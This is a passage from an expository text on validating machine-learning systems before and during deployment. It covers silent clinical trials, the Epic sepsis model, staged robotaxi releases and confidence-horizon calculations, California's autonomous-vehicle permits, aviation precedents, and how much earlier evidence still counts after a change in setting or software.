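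In a more recent trial, reported in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search clinical notes for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs. Up to 40% of patients on these drugs develop such side effects, and finding them usually means reading the notes by hand. The researchers used 26 expert-labelled notes to refine the system's instructions, then tested it on another 263. The system scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting current side effects on the F1 measure, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

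They then ran it silently from May to July 2025 on 884 new notes. For each of six side effects, past and current, the system recorded the severity, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. That made 36 answers per note and 31,824 in all. The F1 score was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones, and the severity grades matched human review in only 62% of notes.

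The 0.92 and the 0.72 are not strictly comparable, because the 0.92 covers detection alone, while the 0.72, the silent score, combines answers to all three questions. But the system also scored at least 0.92 on the other two questions in the earlier test of current side effects, so the change in scoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

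Performance doesn't always fall on new patients. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports an area under the curve of 0.77 on new cases of suspected blood disease, compared with 0.76 on past ones. The 95% confidence interval for the new cases runs from 0.66 to 0.87, so a fairly large drop is still possible.

Hospitals can also use a silent trial to adjust a system before doctors see its outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that the UK's National Health Service first ran in shadow mode. The results helped the team choose the system's settings and prepare a safety case.

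### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals have used a prediction model without first testing it on their own patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the curve of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

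Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the dispute was over how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies and found an average of 0.65, which was closer to the researchers' figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for individual results.

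Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version trains on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve improved clearly, to between 0.82 and 0.92, but false alarms were still common. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

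The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert setting might get far too many alerts or miss many more patients. At the University of Michigan, the model's area under the curve was 0.82 for whole visits, but 0.75 when the researchers judged whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours. They left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, which began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that period.

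The four health systems kept the old model running silently after the new one took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new model did better at all four, but the comparison may favour it slightly because doctors saw only its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert could help create the record that confirmed it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

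### Takeovers and fading attention

In supervised driving, a safety operator is ready to take over, and companies often count disengagements, the times control passes from the software to the operator. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues warned that disengagements per mile is the wrong measure of safety and encourages companies to improve the count instead of the car. A cautious operator or a difficult route raises the count, and a company can lower it by telling operators to wait longer before taking over. Suppose one company's operators take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and prevent one crash, while a rival's take over 20 times in the same distance and prevent five. The rival's software is more dangerous even though its count is lower.

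Disengagement counts can still help a company plan its tests. Zhao and colleagues fitted several models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements. They checked each model's past predictions against later figures and used the errors to correct new forecasts. They did not treat a falling count as proof that the cars were becoming safer.

One reason is that operators may pay less attention as the software improves. The crash rate during supervised driving is roughly

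λ(crash) = λ(dangerous error) × p(operator fails to correct it)

Suppose an early version makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its operator misses 1% of them. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 miles, but its operator has had little to do and misses 20% of them. It crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often, while successful takeovers per mile have fallen by more than 90%. These figures are invented, and the size of the real effect is uncertain. But Zhao and colleagues think better software most likely makes operators less able to take over, because they trust it more and lose track of the situation. The test car in the Tempe crash had a safety operator, and US investigators found that her phone had distracted her.

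Doctors who review a system's advice can make similar mistakes. El Arab and colleagues describe a radiology study with a probable case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated answer. In another study, AI assistance improved readers' average performance but made some of their decisions worse.

### Other people's reactions and rarer events

In a shadow trial the system doesn't act, so the trial can't show how people would respond to its actions. Supervised driving shows some of these responses, such as how drivers behind react when the car brakes too often, but only until the operator takes over. Pedestrians may also behave differently when they can make eye contact with someone at the wheel.

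In medicine, researchers can study these reactions by showing the outputs to only some people. After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues asked 17 research staff to review notes with and without the system's help. With it, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and agreement between reviewers rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect. Fully correct answers became somewhat more common, but the accuracy of the severity grades did not clearly change. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from reviewers following the same wrong suggestions.

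Both arrangements also miss events too rare to occur during the trial. If a silent trial of 884 notes contained no dangerous errors of a certain kind, then by the rule of three, such errors could still occur in as many as one in about 300 notes. A hospital processing 1,000 notes a day could then have about three of them daily. The real limit may be higher, because several notes can come from the same patient, and a trial from May to July includes no winter infections. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends deliberately adding difficult images at this stage, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants. This can show whether the system handles such images, but not how often they will occur.

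In supervised driving, any upper bound on the crash rate that a company calculates from crash-free miles applies to the cars with their operators, not to the cars alone.

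## Choosing the size of the first release and the rate of growth

To learn how a car performs without a safety operator, a company eventually has to let it drive without one. Most companies limit the risk by releasing in stages, and they start each stage only if the results of the last one are good enough. They have to decide how small the first stage should be and how quickly the later ones can grow.

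### Why steps reduce harm

When a system first runs without supervision, developers know the least about how it will behave that way. A small release limits the harm the system can do at this stage and produces evidence they can't get any other way, such as how pedestrians react to a car with nobody at the wheel. If the system turns out to be dangerous, the company can withdraw it before most of the planned use has happened.

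Suppose that a company plans a million trips with a new system. The company believes that the system is safe, but in fact it injures someone once in 10,000 trips. If the company releases it for all the trips at once, it should expect 100 injuries. Suppose instead that the company runs stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 889,000 trips, and halts the release after any stage with an injury. The expected number of injuries in each stage is the number of trips, times the injury rate, times the probability that all earlier stages were clean:

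- 1,000 trips: 0.1
- 10,000 trips: 1 × e^(−0.1) = 0.90
- 100,000 trips: 10 × e^(−1.1) = 3.33
- 889,000 trips: 88.9 × e^(−11.1) = 0.001

The total is about 4.3 injuries instead of 100.

This comparison assumes that a company releasing everything at once can't react until all the trips are over. If it heard of each injury immediately and could stop every car, it would expect about one injury under either plan. In practice, reports arrive late and investigators need time to find out whether the system was at fault, while a large fleet keeps making trips. Releasing in stages limits how many trips can happen before the company knows how the earlier ones went.

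The company doesn't know the true injury rate when it makes its plan, so it should check how the plan would perform at other rates.

| True injury rate | Expected injuries, all at once | Expected injuries, four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 100 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1 in a million trips | 1 | 0.9 |

Across the first three rows, the system's danger varies a hundredfold, but the expected harm from a staged release hardly changes, because the company stops a worse system sooner. This is the main advantage of stages when nobody knows how bad a system might be. Stages protect less well against a moderately bad system. A system that causes one injury in 100,000 trips has about a one-in-three chance of getting through the first three stages, and it would then cause about nine injuries in the last stage. Stages can also hold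 back a good system through bad luck, since one that causes one injury in a million trips still has about a 10% chance of causing an injury in the first three stages.

The size of the first stage should depend on the worst rate of harm the developers consider plausible, because no earlier stage could have revealed it. If the system might injure someone once in 100 trips, 1,000 trips could produce ten injuries. A company willing to risk only one injury should start with 100 trips.

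The harm in later stages depends on how fast the stages grow. If the company starts with 1,000 trips and makes each stage twice as large as the last, the expected number of injuries in the original example falls from 4.3 to 1.5. But the company then needs ten stages to reach a million trips and must review the results after each one.

### The confidence horizon

Companies also need to decide how much further operation a record without mishaps justifies. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this with conservative Bayesian inference, the method described earlier that assumes only what an assessor can defend. They count mishaps caused by the design of the self-driving function and exclude mechanical breakdowns and crashes caused by reckless drivers.

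The assessor starts with P, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all and so would never cause such a mishap. Suppose that P is 0.92. In the remaining 8% of cases, the system causes mishaps at some unknown rate q per trip. Let x = (1 − q)ᵀ be the probability that a system with this rate completes T trips without a mishap. If the system has in fact completed T clean trips, the probability that the next kT trips will also be clean is

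[P + (1 − P) xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) x]

The assessor then finds the value of q that makes this probability lowest. This worst case is an intermediate value, because a system with a very high q would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a very low q would probably get through the next kT trips without one.

For k = 5, the worst faulty system has a 69% chance of completing the first T trips without a mishap. A clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty only from 8% to 5.7%. That faulty system would have an 84% chance of a mishap in the next 5T trips. Multiplying 5.7% by 84% gives a 4.8% chance of a mishap, so the assessor can be just over 95% confident that there won't be one.

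With a prior of 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, the confidence horizon is about five times the amount of clean operation so far. For example, 10,000 clean trips justify another 50,000, and if those are also clean, the 60,000 trips together justify another 300,000. Bishop and colleagues list the prior needed for other multiples.

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
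|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Most of the confidence in a long horizon comes from the prior. An assessor who starts with a prior of 0.5 can justify only one further trip for every five clean ones. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the system has only a one in six chance of avoiding a mishap over a further period five times as long as its past operation.

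The four-stage plan above multiplies operation by about ten at each step, so 95% confidence would require a prior of at least 0.93. With k = 5, each stage could be at most five times as large as all the earlier stages together. If the first stage were 1,000 trips, the later stages would be 5,000, 30,000, 180,000 and the remaining 784,000. For the system that injures someone once in 10,000 trips, this five-stage plan would result in about 2.7 expected injuries instead of 4.3.

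The company can't use this method to justify the first 1,000 trips, because five times zero earlier trips is zero. Before any clean operation, the worst-case confidence equals the prior, 92%, however few trips the company plans. The company has to choose the size of the first stage another way, such as by limiting the harm at the worst plausible rate.

### From trips to months

The people who decide whether a fleet may keep growing usually meet on a fixed schedule, so they need the horizon in months. The conversion is easy if the fleet stays the same size. With k = 5, two clean months justify the other ten months of a one-year pilot, and five clean years justify the next 25 years.

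The calendar horizon of a growing fleet is shorter, because more vehicles share the same number of trips. Suppose that a factory adds r vehicles a month and that each vehicle makes m trips a month. After t months, the fleet has rt vehicles, and its average size so far has been half of that. It has therefore made

rmt²/2

trips. Let h be the horizon in months. By the end of the horizon, the fleet will have made k + 1 times as many trips as it has made so far:

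rm(t + h)²/2 = (k + 1) × rmt²/2

The factors r and m cancel, and taking square roots gives

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, the multiplier is √6 − 1, or about 1.45. After a year of clean operation, the horizon is about 17 months, compared with five years for a fixed fleet. The production rate makes no difference as long as it is constant.

The same reasoning applies to a fleet that doubles at regular intervals. Once the fleet has doubled several times, its total past operation doubles at about the same pace, so the horizon settles at log₂(k + 1) doubling times, or about 2.6 for k = 5. A fleet that doubles every six months then has about 15 months of justified operation ahead of it at any time. A company that wants a horizon of at least a year should wait at least about 4.6 months between doublings.

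Bishop and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical fleet on a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, this record justifies another 600 vehicle-months, enough for those five vehicles to run for ten years. The operator then starts adding 10 vehicles a month. The fleet has 15 vehicles in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, by the end of which it has used all 600 vehicle-months. Starting the expansion therefore cuts the period of justified operation from ten years to ten months, even without a mishap.

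If the operator adds only 3 vehicles a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A sudden increase in production also shortens the horizon for a larger fleet. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. Doubling production cuts it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production cuts it to 4.5 years. After quadrupling, the horizon returns to 7.2 years by the eighth year if the fleet still has no mishaps.

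A 10-month horizon is probably long enough if the operator needs three months to review the record and act on it. It may be too short if some injuries take a year to appear in the records, because the operator may still be counting the trips on which they happened as clean when the horizon ends.

### When the horizon can be trusted

The prior, which is the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, is the hardest part to justify. Hardly anyone could defend a figure of 92% for a neural network that drives in city traffic. Bishop and colleagues consider such a figure plausible for a simple safety subsystem at a protected site, such as one that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle ahead. Even there, expensive development doesn't guarantee a good result. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane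 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

For cars on public roads, they suggest a weaker prior, the probability that the mishap rate is below some very low limit. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a test car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that there will be no accident during the tests. The table's method gives k = 3. One clean month with one car justifies three cars the next month, and those four vehicle-months justify up to twelve cars the month after. If the company stops at nine cars, it will have 13 clean vehicle-months after the third month, which justify another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

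This approximation treats a very low accident rate as zero, so it works only for a short period. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, 100 vehicle-months come to a million kilometres. A car exactly at the limit would have a 1% chance of an accident over that distance, well below the 10% that the assessor accepts. Over 10 million kilometres the chance would be about 10%, and the assessor could no longer ignore it. To use the approximation for longer, the company would need other evidence, such as more simulation, that the true rate is even lower.

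The calculation also assumes that trips are independent and that future trips resemble past ones. A company's first few cars can't cover every district and season in which the later fleet will drive. A company that expands into a new city adds unfamiliar streets as well as more trips, so it shouldn't multiply its old record by five to justify driving there. Trips aren't fully independent either, because one snowstorm can affect the whole fleet.

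Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays the same. This is realistic for mining vehicles, whose operators avoid changing critical functions, but developers of driverless cars update their software often. If they can show that an update doesn't make the car less safe, they can still use the old record, and any error this introduces will make the car seem less safe than it is.

A single mishap removes all of the method's confidence in a system, because the only good systems it allows for are those that never have mishaps. This is reasonable if a car required to crash no more than once per 100 million kilometres crashes in its first 100,000. But a car that is exactly as safe as required still has about a 10% chance of crashing within 10 million kilometres, and about a 50% chance within 70 million. The method therefore suits the early growth of a robotaxi fleet but not most of the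 fleet's life. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which lasts until the fleet has had enough crashes to estimate the rate directly.

### The cost of delay

People keep dying in ordinary traffic while a company waits for more evidence. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes him asking how many more would die if the country waited for perfect cars.

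In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written RAND's mileage study, and her colleague David Groves compared allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios for how the cars are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the early policy also saved lives in the short term in nearly all conditions.

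In the highest estimates, most of the lives saved must come from improvement after release. Even if automated cars did all the driving, a 10% reduction in 35,200 annual deaths would save about 3,500 lives a year, or about 105,000 over 30 years. The higher estimates depend on the cars becoming much safer, and on this happening sooner because more of them are on the road. If the tail of edge cases is heavy, each extra mile may improve the cars less than it does in the model.

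RAND also treats each car's safety as known, but a regulator has to estimate it. A company would need about 22 billion miles of driving, by the RAND formula discussed earlier, to show that its car causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. Nobody can collect that evidence before release, so a regulator who adopts the early policy still doesn't know which cars qualify. Staged release is one way to deal with this, since it allows a company to start early, without a nearly perfect car, but at a small scale.

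Releasing a good system in stages still delays its benefits. Suppose human drivers injure someone once in 100,000 trips, and people will make a million trips over the next year whoever is driving. The company can automate all of these trips now, or spend the year on the first three stages of the earlier plan and leave the other trips to human drivers.

- If the system is good and injures someone once in a million trips, the staged plan has about nine expected injuries instead of one, because people do most of the driving.
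- If the system is bad and injures someone once in 10,000 trips, the staged plan has about 14 expected injuries instead of 100. The system causes about 4.3 of these and human drivers cause the rest.

Staging therefore leads to eight more injuries if the system is good and 86 fewer if it is bad. The two plans have the same expected number of injuries when the probability of a bad system is about 8.5%. If the company has good reason to think the probability is lower, it can expect the faster release to injure fewer people. This is the main case in which staging is the worse choice, and it becomes more likely when the existing alternative is very dangerous. But the company can often reduce the harm from delay by shortening the stages, as long as it still has time to notice injuries between them.

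These figures also leave out the public reaction to a serious early crash. Bishop and colleagues mention that an accident early in a model's life might deter buyers. If a crash delays the adoption of cars that are safer, a rushed release could lead to more deaths, by RAND's reasoning.

### People who did not agree to take part

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no say in whether it shares their street. If the early stages are experiments, these people are subjects who never gave consent. In a medical trial, researchers normally have to explain the risks to participants and let them refuse. Releasing the system in stages also puts the risk on residents of the first city, while people elsewhere get a system whose worst faults have already been fixed.

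The usual reply to the objection about consent is that nobody can ask every pedestrian, and that societies already allow some risks on public roads without each person's consent. Learner drivers, for example, practise in ordinary traffic under rules set by an elected government. A staged release also exposes fewer bystanders to an unproven system than a single large release would, so the objection is even stronger against releasing everything at once.

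This reply is convincing only if the government has good grounds to think that the new cars add little risk, and if it can stop them. A learner has an instructor, and human drivers make different mistakes, whereas every car in a driverless fleet may make the same one. The rules California adopted in 2026 give bystanders some protection. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires a company to show that it can pay for injuries its cars cause, and to tell local authorities in writing which public roads the cars will use, when deployment will start, and on what days and at what times they will run. But the company does not need the local authorities' permission, and residents who object still have to persuade the state.

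### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy lorries, and describe its safety case to the DMV.

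The company has to drive these distances throughout its planned operating domain. To change its operating limits after deployment, it must usually drive another 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of change trigger new requirements, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. A company that wants to expand its driverless testing to a new area must first test there with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

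The distances are far too short to demonstrate safety statistically. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that the car injures someone at most once in about 17,000 miles. That limit is 78 times the US rate used earlier, 77 injuries per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour could drive 50,000 miles in 20 hours. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles for a permit.

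The minimum distance also doesn't depend on how many cars the company plans to run. If an assessor accepts k = 5 and the 50,000 driverless miles were clean, they would justify another 250,000 miles. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 250 days to cover that distance, but a thousand cars would take two and a half days. The permit stages therefore control when a company can remove the driver much better than how fast it can grow afterwards.

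The mileage rule is still a useful check for obvious failures, and it requires companies to test throughout the area they want to serve. The safety case has to supply most of the evidence for rare events. The DMV can have outside experts review it, but Covington points out that the rules forbid an "unreasonable risk" without defining the term. If problems appear after deployment, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast or in what weather its cars drive, so it can reverse one step of an expansion without withdrawing the whole fleet.

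California has also stopped collecting disengagement reports because it judged that they gave little useful information about safety. Companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These events are more common than serious crashes, so if they are related to crash risk, the DMV may notice a problem sooner.

### Steps in aviation

Aircraft rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could demonstrate. For conventional software, Western regulators accept evidence that developers followed strict engineering practices, as Bishop and colleagues describe, and don't ask for statistical proof against design faults. Many of those practices depend on a complete specification, which a learned component lacks.

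The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 2024 roadmap for the safety assurance of AI includes an incremental approach among its guiding principles. The FAA intends to begin with lower-risk uses and apply the experience to more critical ones. This increases the severity of a possible failure step by step, whereas a robotaxi company mainly increases the number of trips. The roadmap also distinguishes a learned system, which stays fixed after training, from a learning system, which continues to change in service. The confidence horizon makes sense only for a learned system, because a system that changes every day has almost no past record.

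Regulators had similarly extended the range of twin-engine aircraft in steps. From the 1950s, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow approved airlines to fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes for those with a good record. An important measure was the rate of engine shutdowns in flight, with a target of about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit.

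A simple calculation shows why this measure was so useful. At the stricter target, each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours. If failures are independent, the chance that the other engine also fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000. With two engines, the rate of losing both in this way is

2 × (1/50,000) × (3/50,000) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Regulators could never have measured such a low rate directly, but shutdowns of one engine were common enough to measure and had a known connection to the disaster, so each extension relied on their rate. The calculation fails if one cause, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake, stops both engines, so the rules also covered maintenance and fuel systems. Driverless cars have no equally good measure yet, because nobody knows how many hard-braking events correspond to one death.

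In 1995 the FAA made an exception to this sequence and approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute flights from its entry into service, after extensive ground and flight tests designed to replace the usual years of airline experience. By then, engineers had a decade of records from earlier twin-engine aircraft on long flights and knew which kinds of failure to test for.

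## Deciding what earlier evidence counts after a change

Each extension of a machine-learning system changes the place, the conditions or the software, which weakens the evidence that justified the extension. The company therefore has to decide at every step how much the system's earlier record still counts, as the FAA did with the Boeing 777.

### Keeping all the evidence or none of it

A company can add its new miles to the old total as if nothing had changed. The Ariane 5 failure mentioned earlier happened this way, after engineers reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, and on its first flight, in 1996, it triggered a fault that had always been in the software but had never shown up on an Ariane 4 flight. One number grew too large for the software to store, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket swerved and broke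 up about 40 seconds after launch.

A company can also discard the old evidence and start again. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. This rule would have prevented the Ariane mistake, but it wastes a lot of information. A company that corrected one street on its cars' map after 275 million miles without a death would have to start counting miles again from zero. It might put off repairing a known fault to protect its record.

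Salako and colleagues argue that a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does. Evidence from before the change is therefore still relevant, though slightly less so, and the hard part is working out how much less.

### Arguing that the new conditions are no worse

As a middle course, the assessor can state a probability that the new context is no worse than the old one. Several industries already reason this way. European railway standards, for example, let engineers argue that a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to an existing one. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that such rules don't specify how much this judgment should count once new evidence arrives.

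Engineers need evidence to support the probability. If they have removed a known defect, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar repairs have made a system worse. Adding an independent safety monitor gives engineers a stronger argument, because the new system should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one did.

Evidence from deliberately difficult tests can also support the claim. Suppose a car crashes once in 10 million dry miles and once in a million wet ones. If half the test miles are wet, the crash rate in the test is 0.55 per million miles. If only 10% of miles in service are wet, the rate there is 0.19. An upper bound on the crash rate from the test therefore also holds in service, even if the engineers don't know the separate wet and dry rates. But they must be right that rain is harder for the car, and not just for human drivers.

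The assessor then applies conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to the old and new failure rates together.

### A winter record used in summer

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues worked through an example in which a car stays in the same city with the same software while the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. She starts with 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most one in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios involve adverse conditions, compared with 14% in winter. Those percentages make the claim plausible, but the 90% is her judgment.

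The car then completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. According to the paper, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises her confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, and these are equivalent to about 120 summer scenarios. These figures are hard to reproduce. The formula that Salako and colleagues published for the same assumptions gives a smaller rise, from about 0.83 to 0.85.

The least favourable prior behind that formula shows why the winter record helps so little. It divides the probability among four possible systems.

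| Possible system | Prior probability | Chance of 200 clean summer scenarios | Chance of those and 1,000 clean winter ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 1 in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons | 70% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Fails in just over 1 in 1,000 in both seasons | 10% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Never fails in winter, fails in just over 1 in 1,000 in summer | 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Always fails in winter, fails in 1 in 10,000 in summer | 10% | 0.98 | 0 |

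The winter record makes it much less likely that the system is bad in both seasons. But it can't count against the possibility that the system is perfect in winter and slightly too dangerous in summer, because only summer driving can expose that danger. Once the winter record has nearly ruled out the first possibility, more winter driving adds little.

More winter evidence eventually lowers confidence. Under the formula, confidence peaks at about 0.86 after 2,200 clean winter scenarios and falls to about 0.05 after 50,000. A good system that fails once in 10,000 scenarios would probably have failed by then, so a system that never fails in winter explains the clean record better. Under this prior, such a system is unsafe in summer.

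Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for a car moving between cities. Their assessor wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one death in 100 million miles in the second city. If she ignores the first city, she needs 75.5 million clean miles in the second. If she is 95% confident that the second city is no worse, 75.5 million clean miles in the first reduce the requirement to about 51 million. The requirement is lowest, at about 17 million, after 460 million miles in the first city, but it rises to about 112 million after 10 billion miles there, which is more than if she had ignored the first city.

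Nothing the assessor stated rules out the belief that a car with a perfect record in one city must be slightly too dangerous in the next. Few engineers would believe this, and Salako and colleagues agree that it looks unreasonable. They suggest treating such a result as a sign that she may have left out something she knows, such as evidence that cars that do very well in one city tend to do well in others. They also warn her not to try several versions of her beliefs and report the most favourable answer.

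### Moving to harder conditions

In the seasonal example, the system moves to easier conditions, but companies usually extend a system to harder ones. A taxi service might begin in a dry city and later add a snowy one, and it could not justifiably be 90% confident that the snowy city is no worse.

The old record can become useless for this calculation when the assessor is less confident. Suppose the assessor in the seasonal example is only 70% confident that the new season is no worse. The formula of Salako and colleagues then gives a confidence of about 0.76 from 1,000 clean scenarios in the old season and 200 in the new one, but 0.83 from the 200 new ones alone. The old record had helped only by making it less likely that the system is bad in both seasons, and the worst case at 70% confidence doesn't include that possibility. This happens whenever the assessor's confidence that the new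 conditions are no worse is lower than her confidence that the system met its engineering goal.

The company can still reuse part of its record. If dry days in the new city resemble dry days in the old one, it can make the "no worse" argument for those days alone and collect new evidence for snow. It can also plan ahead by doing more of its supervised driving in the hardest conditions it expects to meet, so that later steps take it into easier conditions.

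### Software updates

The August 2026 example assumes the software doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates for future work. Salako and colleagues' formulas can compare two versions of a system in the same place, but only if the old version has never failed. They therefore don't cover the common case in which a company updates software because it has failed.

Engineers usually check an update by regression testing, which means running the new version on a fixed set of earlier cases. Each past failure becomes a test, such as a simulated scene with a road worker holding a stop sign, and the set also includes situations the old version handled well. If the new version fails a test the old one passed, engineers investigate before releasing it. They should keep some variants of each past failure out of the training data, since a model may learn to handle one recording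 of a flooded street without learning to handle floods in general.

Testing only the cases an update was meant to fix is not enough, because retraining can break behaviour that worked. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for every input, so adjusting them to improve its response to school buses can also change its response to fire engines. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" when retraining causes a severe loss of earlier abilities.

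An update that improves the average can still make some cases worse. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Some of the researchers work for its maker, IMVARIA. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In the same 300 patients, version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. These figures imply that the two versions disagreed about ten patients. Version 2 was right about eight of them but wrong about the other two, whom version 1 had classified correctly.

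For situations missing from the collection, the company needs experience with the new version, but frequent updates leave each version with little. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive 100 miles a day and receive an update every month. Each version drives about 3 million miles. If nobody is injured, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one injury per million miles, which is above the US rate used earlier. The same kind of claim about deaths would require 275 million miles with one version, which would take the fleet seven and a half years.

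The argument that each version is no worse than the last also weakens as updates accumulate. If the company is 95% confident about each monthly update, and the updates are independent, the chance that none of the year's 12 updates made the car worse is about 54%.

A company can keep more of its evidence by combining several changes in one update, or by leaving parts of the system unchanged. IMVARIA kept version 1 for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, 29 of the 300 in the study, so the earlier evidence about version 1 still applies to those patients. But waiting to combine changes leaves known faults in service for longer.

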